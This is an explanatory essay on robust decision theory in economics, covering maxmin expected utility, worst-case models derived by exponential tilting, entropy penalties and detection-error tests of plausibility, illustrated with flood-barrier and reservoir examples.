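# Displaying and Checking the Worst-Case Model: Robust Monetary Policy, Climate Policy and Arguments about AI Risk

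## What does it mean to judge a policy rule by its worst-case model?

A policy rule specifies in advance how an authority will respond to what it observes, such as how far a central bank will raise its interest rate when inflation climbs, or how heavily a government will tax carbon as evidence about warming comes in. Economists usually derive such rules from a probability model of the economy or the climate. Every such model is an approximation, and a rule that performs very well when the model is right may perform badly when the model is slightly wrong. Robust decision theory is the study of how to choose when the decision maker has a model but distrusts it and cannot say exactly where it fails.

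Lars Peter Hansen of the University of Chicago and Thomas Sargent of New York University brought much of this theory into macroeconomics from control engineering, where designers want a controller to keep working even if the machine differs from its blueprint. Their paper *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) describes someone who wants a decision rule to work well for a set of models surrounding the one they have. Climate economists later adopted the same methods. The question of whether a frightening possibility should guide policy also arises in the dispute about restricting artificial intelligence.

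An analyst who computes a robust rule can also compute the probability distribution that the rule guards against, show it to other people, and ask whether they find it believable.

### The baseline and the worst case

A reservoir manager must decide how full to keep the reservoir. She has a probability model of rainfall, built from past records, that she regards as the best available approximation. This is her baseline model, which economists also call the reference, benchmark or approximating model. The records are short and the land upstream has changed, so she also considers a set of models close to the baseline, some predicting more rain and some less. A robust rule is one she picks because it performs acceptably across that whole set.

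The worst-case model is the probability distribution, among those she considers, under which a given rule does worst, so it depends on the rule. If she keeps the reservoir full, her worst case is a model in which heavy rain is common and water flows over the dam, and if she keeps it nearly empty, her worst case is a model in which droughts are common. Each of these models still gives ordinary years some probability, so a worst-case model is different from a worst outcome. A flood is an outcome, and it has some probability under the baseline too; the worst-case model changes the odds.

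### The maxmin rule

The standard way to turn this caution into a rule of choice comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 black or red balls. Subjects know that urn A holds 50 of each colour, but they aren't told the mix in urn B. They win $100 if they correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

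No single probability for urn B fits those preferences. If the subject thought one colour more likely in urn B, a bet on that colour would have a better than even chance of winning, and she should prefer it to any bet on urn A. If she thought the colours equally likely, she should not care which urn she bets on. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain her choices by saying that she has too little information to form a single prior (a probability distribution held before the evidence arrives). She keeps a set of priors instead and values each bet at its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set. Maxmin expected utility is the rule of choosing the act for which this lowest value is highest. If her set includes every possible mix, her worst case for a bet on black from urn B is an urn with no black balls, and her worst case for a bet on red is an urn with no red ones.

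Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, two of them distinctive. Under certainty independence, mixing each of two acts with the same sure prospect never reverses their ranking. Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them, at known odds, at least as much as either. The mixture can serve as a hedge. If a fair coin picks the colour to bet on, the subject has an even chance of winning, whatever urn B contains. Their theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet these and some routine conditions ranks acts as if by the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The theorem does not establish which priors ought to be in the set, so a person could satisfy every condition with a set full of distributions that no informed observer would find credible.

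How much this matters depends on whether the priors disagree about which choice is better. In a later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and two co-authors call a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. If the reservoir manager finds that a lower water level does better under all her models, she doesn't need to defend any one of them. She needs the worst case to justify her choice only when some of her models favour one level and some another.

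### Acting on one distribution

A person who follows the maxmin rule often chooses the same policy rule as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who believes the worst-case model, even though she seems not to have committed herself to any single distribution. This happens when there is a saddle point, meaning that the policy rule is the best reply to its own worst-case model and that model is the worst one for the rule. The order of choosing then makes no difference (the maximum of the minimum equals the minimum of the maximum).

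Statisticians call this distribution the least favourable prior when it ranges over parameters or rival models. Hansen and Sargent (2022) note in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that if the maxmin plan is the unique best plan under some prior, it is also admissible. This means that no other plan does at least as well under every model and better under some.

The least favourable prior can be mild. Suppose Ellsberg's subject can bet on black from urn B, bet on red from urn B, or toss a fair coin to choose the colour. The maxmin rule picks the coin, because it guarantees her an even chance of winning and neither colour guarantees her anything. The prior that supports this choice makes black and red equally likely. It is least favourable because under any other prior she could bet on the more likely colour and have a better than even chance. Under the even prior, betting on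 either colour is just as good as tossing the coin. Similarly, if the robust water level for the reservoir lies between full and empty, the distribution behind it must give enough weight to both floods and droughts to make a level in between the best choice.

Once the coin chooses the colour, every mix of balls is equally bad for the subject, so the rule has no unique worst case. An analyst should show the distribution to which the rule is a best reply, because that is the informative one.

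### Good's criterion

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, recommended the minimax rule, which makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that this is equivalent to maxmin utility. Wald thought the rule generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) suggested instead that a minimax solution is "reasonable if and only if the least favorable initial distribution is reasonable", judged by the decision maker's own beliefs. Hansen and Sargent use the passage as the epigraph to their 2022 paper.

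Wald treats ignorance as enough to justify caution, but Good argues that a cautious person must also examine the probability distribution that would justify her choice and be willing to accept it. On Good's view, she can't fully defend a rule by saying that she is only being careful.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, statisticians at Berkeley, made the matching complaint in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952) that minimax can make us act on a prior that we are confident is false. In a textbook example, a statistician wants to estimate a drug's cure rate from a trial and measures her loss by the squared error. The minimax estimate is the one she would reach if she had started with a bell-shaped prior that is centred on a cure rate of one half and narrows as the planned trial gets larger. The prior's standard deviation is about 15 percentage points with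 100 patients and about 5 with 10,000. She would thus begin more certain that the drug cures about half of all patients merely because she had planned a larger trial. Nobody holds beliefs like that, but they are not obvious from the formula for the estimate, so one has to work out the prior to see them.

Hodges and Lehmann proposed to keep a limit on the worst case but loosen it. The maximum expected loss could exceed its minimax value by at most a fixed amount, and within that limit the decision maker would choose the procedure that does best on average under a prior guessed from past experience. Good kept the minimax rule and added a test to it. Both proposals assume that the decision maker knows something about which priors are credible. People who turn to minimax because they cannot name a prior may still know this much, since rejecting a distribution takes much less knowledge than selecting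 one. The reservoir manager may not know how to weigh her wet models against her dry ones and still be sure that it will not rain every day in the coming summer.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

What one has to find credible depends on the kind of doubt built into the calculation. Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds. Risk is the uncertainty that remains within a given model. Even if the manager knew the true odds of rain, she would not know whether it will rain in March. Ambiguity is not knowing how to weight several stated models, such as one in which the old rainfall pattern continues and one in which the region slowly dries out. Misspecification is the possibility that every stated model is wrong in ways she cannot list.

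Hansen and Sargent call the stated models "structured", meaning that each has a few parameters and somebody had a reason for writing it down. To allow for misspecification, they surround each one with "unstructured" alternatives, which need only be statistically close to it. Their earlier work used a single baseline and did not distinguish rival theories from the other alternatives near it. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023) separates the two doubts, placing ambiguity in the prior over models and misspecification in the probabilities that each model assigns to outcomes. The worst case therefore has two parts, a pessimistic set of weights on the stated models and a pessimistic distortion of each model. An observer may accept one part but not the other. For example, a hydrologist could think it fair to give the drying model more weight and still find the distortion added to it absurd.

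The two doubts also suit different mathematical treatments. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a prior is either in the set or out of it, and all those in the set count equally. The alternative is to allow any distribution but penalize it for its distance from the baseline, with a weight called the penalty parameter. A low weight permits a very pessimistic worst case, while a very high one makes the worst case nearly the same as the baseline.

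Hansen and Sargent prefer the penalty for misspecification because maxmin preferences, once made consistent over time, can produce a worst case that fails Good's criterion. Suppose the manager revisits her plan every month and wants the plan she makes in January to be one she will still wish to follow in June. This property is called dynamic consistency, and maxmin preferences often lack it. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to restore it by enlarging the set of models. Their method takes the month-by-month probabilities from every model in the set and adds all the ways of stringing them together. If the manager began with one persistently wet climate and one persistently dry one, the enlarged set also contains climates that switch between the two from one month to the next. Her worst case may now be one of these hybrids, which she never thought possible, and it can then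 fail Good's criterion. Hansen and Sargent find that this typically happens when the set is meant to cover misspecification as they measure it.

### The practice in steps

Put in order, the practice that follows from Good's criterion looks like this:

1. Choose a baseline model, or a small family of stated models with baseline weights.
2. Choose how far to depart from it, either by drawing a set of alternative distributions or by fixing a penalty for distance.
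3. Solve for the rule that does best when judged by its worst case.
4. Calculate the distribution to which that rule is the best reply.
5. Show the distribution in terms that outsiders can judge, such as how often it implies a drought.
6. Ask whether it is plausible, using statistical tests where data exist and informed judgement where they do not.
7. If it is not plausible, go back to the second step, change the set or the penalty, and solve again.

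Hansen and Sargent treat the last step more as exploration than as repair. They suggest, "in the spirit of Good", varying two penalties, one for doubts about the prior and one for doubts about the models, and observing how the rule and its worst case change together. This reduces a set of doubts too complex for anyone to survey to a two-dimensional family of distributions that a decision maker can examine.

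They acknowledge that this goes beyond the decision theory itself. Strictly, the penalties express how much a particular person worries about uncertainty, and a theory of preferences gives no more reason to criticize that worry than to criticize a dislike of risk. Good's criterion does give a reason, and the econometrician Christopher Sims objected to robust monetary policy on similar grounds. A central bank acts for the public, so it cannot defend an interest rate by citing its own worry about uncertainty. If it sets the penalty very low, it will get a very cautious rule, and under the fifth step it must publish the grim distribution that makes the rule look sensible.

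## How is the worst-case model calculated?

Hansen and Sargent calculate a worst-case model by treating the decision as a game. A planner chooses a rule, then an imagined opponent who has seen the rule chooses probabilities that raise its expected loss. The opponent may pick any distribution but is penalized for departing from the planner's baseline model. In QuantEcon's *Robustness*, an open lecture with computer code, the planner invents this malevolent opponent only to learn how badly each rule could do under models close to her own.

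The price is the penalty parameter, ξ, times the relative entropy of the opponent's distribution. Write p(s) for the baseline probability of a state s, such as a flood, and p\*(s) for the probability that the opponent gives it. Relative entropy is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, weighted by the opponent's probabilities:

relative entropy = Σ p\*(s) ln[p\*(s)/p(s)]

Each logarithm measures how strongly one observation of that state would favour the opponent's distribution over the baseline. Relative entropy is therefore the average evidence against the baseline that each observation would provide if the opponent's distribution were true. It is zero if he changes nothing and infinite if he gives any probability to an event that the baseline rules out, so he can only reweight outcomes that the baseline contains. If an analyst leaves a catastrophe out of her baseline, it will not appear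 in her worst case, however low she sets ξ.

### The exponential tilt

Let L(s) be the loss that a rule brings in state s. The opponent maximises

Σ p\*(s) L(s) − ξ Σ p\*(s) ln[p\*(s)/p(s)]

subject to his probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum he cannot gain by moving a sliver of probability from one state to another, so L(s) − ξ ln[p\*(s)/p(s)] must have the same value in every state. Rearranging gives

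p\*(s) = p(s) exp(L(s)/ξ) / E[exp(L/ξ)]

where E is the average under the baseline. The opponent multiplies each state's baseline probability by exp(loss/ξ) and then rescales, a procedure that statisticians call exponential tilting. If the planner puts these probabilities back into his objective, most of the terms cancel and leave ξ ln E[exp(L/ξ)], which we can call the rule's robust loss. She picks the rule with the lowest one.

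The tilted distribution is his only best choice. Any other distribution lowers his payoff by exactly ξ times its relative entropy from the tilted one (Hashidate, 2026, *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*).

### A flood barrier

Suppose a town's baseline model gives a 10% chance of a flood in the coming year. A flood would cause a loss of 1, which is the unit for all costs here. A barrier would cost 0.1 and cut the flood loss to 0.2. The expected loss is 0.10 without the barrier and 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12 with it, so a planner who trusts the baseline does not build the barrier.

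Suppose she sets ξ at 0.5. Without the barrier, the loss is 1 higher in a flood year than in a dry year, so the opponent multiplies the odds of a flood by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The baseline odds of 1 to 9 become 7.4 to 9, a probability of 45%. The town's expected loss rises to 0.451. Subtracting the opponent's penalty, 0.5 times a relative entropy of 0.408, gives a robust loss of 0.247.

With the barrier, a flood costs 0.2 more than a dry year. The town pays for the barrier whether or not it floods, so the barrier's cost does not affect this difference. The opponent multiplies the odds of a flood by exp(0.2/0.5), or about 1.5, which raises the flood probability only to 14%. The robust loss is 0.124, so the planner builds the barrier.

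Building is the better choice whenever the probability of a flood, p, exceeds 0.1 + 0.2p, that is, when p exceeds 12.5%. Someone who thinks the true figure could well be 14% can therefore accept her decision. The 45% was calculated for the rule she rejected and shows how exposed the town would be without a barrier, so she does not have to defend it as an estimate of the flood risk. A critic would be wrong to complain that the town was building because of an absurd belief in a 45% flood risk, and a planner would be wrong to publish the 45% to drum up support.

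The worst case to inspect is therefore the one for the recommended rule. A worst case also depends on what is at stake. Hansen and Sargent describe a statistician who must decide which of two models generated her data. If correct identification is worth 1 under either model, the least favourable prior, with no penalty, gives each model a probability of 0.5. If identifying the second model is worth only half as much, the prior gives the first model 0.22 and the second 0.78. Her data and the two models are the same in both cases, so a worst-case probability should not be read as a forecast.

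### Changing the penalty

The penalty parameter has the same units as the losses, so a value of 0.5 means nothing by itself. A planner who restated every loss in cents instead of dollars would have to multiply ξ by 100 to keep the same worst case. Analysts often choose ξ by asking how easily a statistical test could tell the worst case from the baseline. Here is the flood example at several values:

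| ξ | Robust loss, no barrier | Robust loss, barrier | Worst-case flood probability, no barrier | Worst-case flood probability, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.100 | 0.120 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.120 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 15% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.122 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.124 | 45% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.551 | 0.132 | 94% | 23% |

The barrier has the lower robust loss once ξ falls below about 2.4. But the worst-case probability calculated for the barrier doesn't exceed the 12.5% break-even until ξ falls below about 0.8. Between those two values, the planner prefers the barrier on robust loss even though she would not build it if she believed its worst case. There is no saddle point, because she has only two options.

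The gap disappears if she can build part of the barrier, with cost and protection both proportional to the share she builds. She builds 62% of it at ξ = 2 and 94% at ξ = 1. In both cases the worst-case probability is exactly 12.5%, which makes her indifferent between building more and building less, much as Ellsberg's subject is indifferent between the colours under an even prior. An analyst with discrete options should therefore check that the recommended rule is the best response to the distribution displayed.

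### A price or a limit

The planner can set a fixed limit on the relative entropy between the opponent's distribution and the baseline, instead of penalizing the opponent for it. The opponent then chooses the worst distribution within that limit. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) represent the permitted distributions as a ball around the baseline. Wald's minimax opponent has no such limit, so he puts all the probability on whichever state is worst for the chosen act. Watson and Holmes object that he does this regardless of the evidence about which states are plausible.

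For any one rule, a penalty on relative entropy and a limit on it can lead to the same worst case. The penalty ξ that matches a given limit is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the opponent could increase expected loss as the limit is raised. With the barrier in place, a limit of 0.0089 gives the same 14% as a penalty of 0.5.

The two approaches differ when the planner compares rules. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of relative entropy, the opponent uses 0.408 units against the undefended town but only 0.0089 against the town with a barrier, because he can do less damage there. Under a limit, he uses the whole allowance against both. If the limit is 0.0089, he sets the flood probability at 14% whether or not the town has a barrier. The planner still builds, since she expects to lose 0.142 without the barrier and 0.128 with it, but the 45% flood probability that the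 penalty produced for the undefended town does not arise. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connected the two games for decisions that unfold over time and related them to maxmin expected utility. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) adds that an outside observer cannot tell from behaviour which game a decision maker has in mind, although the two rank plans differently.

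An entropy limit can also lead to inaction. In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), investors with a limit do not trade at all under some conditions, while investors with a penalty always take some position. A very small position gives the opponent little to gain, so under a penalty the opponent barely tilts the odds against it. Under a limit, the opponent tilts the odds as far as the limit allows, even against a very small position, and this can turn a promising bet into a losing one.

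The planner may also be sure of something, such as the average of a shock, and forbid the opponent to change it. The plain tilt would usually violate this restriction, so the exponent needs an extra term to enforce it, as in *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021).

Sometimes no worst case exists. The tilting formula works only if E[exp(L/ξ)] is finite, which is guaranteed when losses have an upper bound. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, this expectation is infinite for every ξ of 1 or less. If the probability of large losses shrinks only as a power of their size, it is infinite for every ξ, and the opponent can make the expected loss as high as he likes with almost no relative entropy. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) shows that even when the worst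 expected loss is finite, there may be no distribution that attains it. The distributions that come close then cluster around a function that may not be a probability distribution. When no worst case exists, an analyst can show people a nearly worst case, but she has to explain how she picked it.

### Shocks over time

A rule for interest rates or carbon taxes stays in force for many years, and the opponent can tilt the odds in each of them. Fortunately the relative entropy of a whole history is the sum of the expected relative entropies of its steps. The planner can therefore work backwards and solve a one-period game at each date. If J is the robust loss from a given date onwards and β is the discount factor, then

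J(now) = loss now + βξ ln E[exp(J(next period)/ξ)]

The opponent tilts next period's probabilities according to J, so he accounts for all the later damage a bad shock would do. Hansen and Sargent discount his relative entropy at the same rate as the losses. They point out that without discounting, a finite allowance of entropy would let him depart from the baseline only temporarily, whereas with discounting he can maintain a distortion for ever.

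In many economic models the shocks are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let σ be the exposure of the state to a shock, meaning how far one unit of the shock moves it, and let V′ be the marginal value of the state, meaning how much one more unit of it adds to future welfare. A shock of size w then changes welfare by about σV′w. The opponent multiplies the bell curve by exp(−σV′w/ξ), and the result, after rescaling, is another bell curve with the same variance and a mean of

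h = −(1/ξ) σV′

We can check this formula using the entropy penalty. Shifting the mean by h produces a relative entropy of h²/2, so the worst-case h minimizes σV′h + ξh²/2, which gives the same formula.

If a one-unit shock to monthly inflow changes the reservoir manager's stored water by 10 units, an extra unit of water is worth 0.01 and ξ is 0.5, then h is −0.2. The opponent therefore lowers average inflow by a fifth of a standard deviation every month. She would not notice this in a single month, but if the value of an extra unit stays the same for a year, the shortfall adds up to 2.4 monthly standard deviations, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation of annual inflow. When the reservoir is nearly full, more water does harm, so V′ is negative and the opponent raises average inflow instead. Because the worst case changes with the water level, she would have to show how the shift in inflow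 varies with that level.

With several shocks, each mean shifts in proportion to the exposure to that shock times marginal value, so the worst case also shows which errors in the decision-maker's model would hurt most. In continuous time, the worst case can change only the mean, because someone watching continuously could detect a change in volatility at once, which makes the relative entropy of such a change infinite. In discrete time, it can change the variance too. When losses are quadratic, as in QuantEcon's lecture, the worst-case shocks remain normal but have a new mean and a larger variance.

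These shifts can be hard to infer from what people do. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes a household that saves against an uncertain income. If the household trusts its model, the size of the income shocks doesn't affect its saving rule. If it doubts the model, it forecasts income with the shifted means, and larger shocks do affect the rule because they increase its exposure. With estimates from postwar American data, the doubts affect consumption and saving exactly as an increase in the discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995 would. Because a household that doubts its model saves the same amount as a more patient one that trusts it, an observer would need other evidence, such as the prices they put on assets, to tell them apart.

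### Jumps

Some changes are sudden jumps, such as a financial crisis or the collapse of an ice sheet. In a short interval such an event either happens or doesn't, so the calculation is the same as for the flood. The opponent multiplies the baseline rate of the event by exp((welfare before − welfare after)/ξ). If the event has a baseline rate of 1% a year and would reduce welfare by 1, its worst-case rate at ξ = 0.5 is 7.4% a year. If it would reduce welfare by 0.5, the rate is 2.7%. When a harmful jump may be large or small, he makes both sizes more frequent and increases the share of large ones. The invention of a cheap clean fuel would be a jump that raises welfare, so he makes it rarer.

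The worst-case shift in a shock's mean grows in proportion to the welfare at stake, but the worst-case rate of a jump grows exponentially. An event that reduced welfare by 3 and was expected once a century would happen about four times a year in the worst-case model. A value of ξ that gives a sensible worst case for ordinary shocks can therefore give a ridiculous one for catastrophes in the same model.

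### Separate prices for ambiguity and misspecification

So far the planner has had a single baseline. Suppose instead that she has two stated models of the flood risk and gives them equal weight. One is for a stable climate, with a flood probability of 5%, and the other is for a wetter climate, with a probability of 15%. The average probability is still 10%. She may have the weights wrong, which is ambiguity, or both models may be wrong, which is misspecification.

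Hansen and Sargent penalize the opponent for changing the weights on the models, using the parameter ξ₁, and for changing the probabilities within a model, using ξ₂. The planner first calculates a robust loss for each model, using ξ₂. She then uses these as the losses in a second game, with models in place of states. In that game, the opponent multiplies each model's weight by exp(robust loss/ξ₁) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

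If both penalty parameters are 0.5 and the planner keeps the barrier, the opponent raises the flood probability from 5% to 7% in the stable model and from 15% to 21% in the wetter one, but he raises the weight on the wetter model only from 50% to 51%. The overall flood probability is then 14%, and nearly all of the pessimism that justifies the barrier is about misspecification. If the planner trusted both models and doubted only their weights, the worst-case probability at ξ₁ = 0.5 would be about 10.1%, and she would not build. She would have to reduce ξ₁ below 0.02 to raise the probability past the break-even, and no value of ξ₁ could raise it past 15%, the highest figure in either model. A critic would therefore barely weaken her case by disputing the chance of a wetter climate, and has to ask instead why she thinks both models may understate the risk.

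The overall figure matches the earlier 14% because the two penalties are equal here. Hashidate proves that the two-step calculation reduces to a single penalty on the average forecast if and only if they are equal. When they differ, the planner's overall caution depends on how much of the variation in a rule's results comes from disagreement among the models. This share differs from rule to rule, so no single baseline and penalty can reproduce her choices. An analyst who averages her models first and then applies one penalty is in effect assuming that she doubts her weights and her models equally. Hansen and Sargent find that assumption too constraining for many problems. They cite continuous-time work in which *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) splits relative entropy into a part for the next observation and a part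 for the unknown parameter.

Hansen and Sargent had proposed a criterion of this kind in 2022 without deriving it from conditions on preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, supply the derivation. Their decision maker has a set Q of structured models and fears that none of them is correct. She considers every distribution p and charges each one for its distance c(p, q) from the nearest structured model q:

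value of a rule = min over p of { expected utility under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

If c is ξ₂ times relative entropy, the formula gives the same result as calculating the robust value under each structured model and taking the lowest. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt", in which each model counts for less the further it is from Q. If ξ₂ is infinite, the unstructured models drop out and the formula becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule over Q.

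The derivation uses two rankings of rules, adapted from *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. In the "mental" ranking, one rule beats another only if its robust value is at least as high under every structured model, so many pairs are left unranked. The "behavioural" ranking covers every pair, because the decision maker eventually has to choose. Two conditions link the rankings. Consistency requires her to follow the mental ranking wherever it ranks a pair. Caution requires her to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain rule unless the rule beats the sure outcome in the mental ranking, and this makes her take the lowest value over Q.

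The flood planner also has to give up part of Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, because mixing two rules with the same sure prospect can now reverse their ranking. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of facing this choice and otherwise loses nothing. This divides every loss by ten, which has the same effect as raising ξ from 0.5 to 5, and at that value she no longer builds. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep a weaker condition, under which she can replace one sure prospect with another without changing her ranking, as long as the odds of the mixture stay the same. They show that the stronger condition would make her indifferent to misspecification. Any rule that puts a finite penalty on relative entropy depends on the size of the stakes in this way.

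Taking the lowest value over Q ignores any weights the decision maker puts on her models, and corresponds to letting ξ₁ fall to zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend their analysis to a criterion with a prior over Q, and the two-step calculation with ξ₁ and ξ₂ is the relative-entropy version of that criterion. Hansen and Sargent suggest dividing the doubts further. In climate policy, for example, an analyst could introduce doubts one at a time about how much emissions warm the planet, how much warming harms the economy and whether clean technologies will arrive, and see which changes the recommended policy most. The separate effects need not add up to the effect of all the doubts together.

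## How do analysts test whether the worst case is plausible?

A low enough ξ produces an absurd worst case, so an analyst who wants to defend a robust rule has to show that its worst case is not too far-fetched. Economists usually do this by calculating how easily a statistician could tell the worst case from the baseline. They can also ask experts to review the implied probabilities, or compare the worst case with households' and investors' actual forecasts.

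### Telling two models apart

The detection error probability is the chance that a statistician would pick the wrong model when using a series of data to choose between the baseline and the worst case. She knows that one of the two generated the data and that both are equally likely to be true. She calculates how probable the data are under each model (the model's likelihood) and picks the model with the higher likelihood. At 50% she does no better than guessing at random, and near zero she would almost never confuse the two.

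Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, estimate the detection error probability by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial series from the baseline, each as long as the real record, and count how often the worst case has the higher likelihood. Then they generate series from the worst case and count how often the baseline has the higher likelihood. The detection error probability is the average of the two frequencies. It falls as ξ falls, so an analyst can choose an acceptable probability and find the ξ that produces it.

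When shocks are normal with a variance of one and the worst case shifts their mean by h in every period, there is no need to simulate. After T periods, the log-likelihood ratio of the worst case to the baseline is h times the sum of the shocks, minus Th²/2. If the baseline is true, this ratio is normally distributed with a mean of −Th²/2 and a standard deviation of h√T. The statistician errs when it comes out positive. By symmetry she is just as likely to err if the worst case is true, so

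detection error = Φ(−h√T/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and h is the size of the shift regardless of its sign. With h = 0.5, the error is about 11% after 25 periods and 0.6% after 100. The reservoir manager's worst case lowered average inflow by 0.2 standard deviations a month. A statistician would confuse it with the baseline 36% of the time after one year of records, 14% after ten years and 6% after twenty.

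In the flood example, an analyst would count floods. With 50 years of records, she would confuse the barrier's worst case, a 14% chance of a flood each year, with the 10% baseline about a third of the time. She would confuse the undefended town's worst case, a 45% chance, with the baseline less than 1% of the time, so it matters which of the two worst cases she tests.

Exact error rates are hard to calculate when the shift in the mean changes with the state of the economy. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use an upper bound that the statistician Herman Chernoff devised in 1952. The average error equals half the expected value, under the baseline, of either the likelihood ratio or 1, whichever is smaller. That smaller number never exceeds the square root of the ratio, and the square root is easy to average.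 For a constant shift the result is

detection error ≤ ½ exp(−Th²/8)

The term h²/8 is the Chernoff rate, the speed at which the bound shrinks as data accumulate. (With several shocks, h² becomes |h|², the sum of the squared shifts.) The bound's half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, is ln 2 divided by this rate, or about 5.5/h² periods. The half-life is 22 periods for h = 0.5 and 139 months, about eleven and a half years, for the reservoir. Doubling the shift cuts the half-life to a quarter.

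The half-life describes the bound, not the error itself. For h = 0.5 and 25 periods, the bound is 23%, about twice the true error. Anderson and colleagues call their bounds weak but find that they follow the same pattern as the true errors. Usefully, an analyst can calculate the rate separately for each state, such as a full reservoir and an empty one. A different formula gives the rate for jumps. If the worst case raises the frequency of a disaster from 1% to 7.4% a year, the half-life is about 46 years.

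### Where to draw the line

No theorem fixes the error rate at which a worst case becomes acceptable. Hansen and colleagues recommend only "a reasonable number". Anderson and colleagues, assuming 200 quarters of data, call shifts of slightly less than 0.2 standard deviations a quarter difficult to detect and shifts of 0.4 easy. The error rate is about 10% for a shift of 0.18 and 0.2% for one of 0.4. In *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) aim for an overall error rate of 20%.

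Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, apply the usual standards of significance testing. They exclude a model if a test that wrongly rejects the baseline 5% of the time would detect that model at least 80% of the time. For a constant shift in the mean, this cutoff corresponds to a detection error of about 11%. The common range of 10% to 20% is thus a convention, and the table shows what that range permits.

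| Detection error | Largest shift, 25 observations | Largest shift, 100 observations | Odds for the baseline if the observed shocks average zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 27 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.33 | 224 to 1 |

The last column is included because the detection error depends on the length of the record but not on what happened in it. Analysts often estimate the baseline from the same record, which forces the observed shocks to average about zero. The likelihood ratio then favours the baseline by exp(Th²/2) to 1. If a worst case only just meets the 10% standard, the real data were 27 times less probable under it than under the baseline. That sounds much less reassuring than "hard to detect", and analysts can easily publish both the detection error and the likelihood ratio.

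### Hard to detect does not mean likely

The detection error does not depend on the sign of h, so a fall in average inflow of 0.2 standard deviations is as hard to detect as a rise of the same size. The test gives the reservoir manager no reason to take the drier model more seriously than the wetter one. It also assumes that the baseline and the worst case begin with equal probability, which few people would accept for a distribution built to be as damaging as possible. If she began by giving the worst case a 1% chance and the data cannot separate the models, she should still give it about 1%. Anderson and colleagues call the statistical problem "too simple" because it compares only two equally probable models, treats both mistakes as equally serious and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data.

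For some quantities, every distribution passes the test. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) gives an example from the labour market, where wages and employment respond to shifts in both supply and demand. Data on wages and employment reveal their variances and covariance, which only confine the elasticity of labour supply (how strongly employment responds to the wage when demand shifts) to a range. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the elasticity lies between 0.5 and 2, and more data will not narrow that range. Every distribution over the range makes the data equally probable, so the detection error stays at 50%.

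The length of the record matters as much as the cut-off. To hold the detection error constant as the record grows, an analyst must shrink h in proportion to 1/√T. If the marginal value of the state stays the same, four times as much data requires twice the ξ. A town with long records would therefore adopt a bolder rule than an identical town with short ones, which makes sense if the older records come from the same climate. Suppose the reservoir manager has twenty years of data, but the land upstream changed eight years ago. Her worst case has a detection error of 6% if she uses the whole record and 16% if she uses only the last eight years. It fails the 10% standard with the whole record and passes with the shorter one, and she can't use the statistical test to decide which record is right.

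Balter and Pelsser instead set T to the number of future years over which the decision maker expects the baseline's structure to hold. A longer T shrinks the set of permitted models, because she would have more time to discover a mistake. Anderson and colleagues assume a decision maker who never revises her model. They justify this by arguing that she discounts the future and that the evidence would arrive too slowly to be worth waiting for. This argument is persuasive when the half-life is decades, but much less so when it is two years.

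Very different worst cases can also have the same error rate. Hansen and Sargent (2010) study a consumer who cannot tell whether growth in American consumption since 1948 has a very persistent component. In their first calculation, they set the penalty on doubts about how the economy evolves using an error rate of 40%, then set the penalty on doubts about the hidden state of the economy and the weights on the two models so that the overall error rate is 20%. In the second, they remove the doubts about how the economy evolves and lower the other penalty until the overall error rate is again 20%. The consumer sometimes fears good news about consumption in the first calculation, because of how it changes the weights she gives to the two models, but she does so much less often in the second. Since both worst cases have the same overall error rate, analysts cannot use it to judge which is more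 credible.

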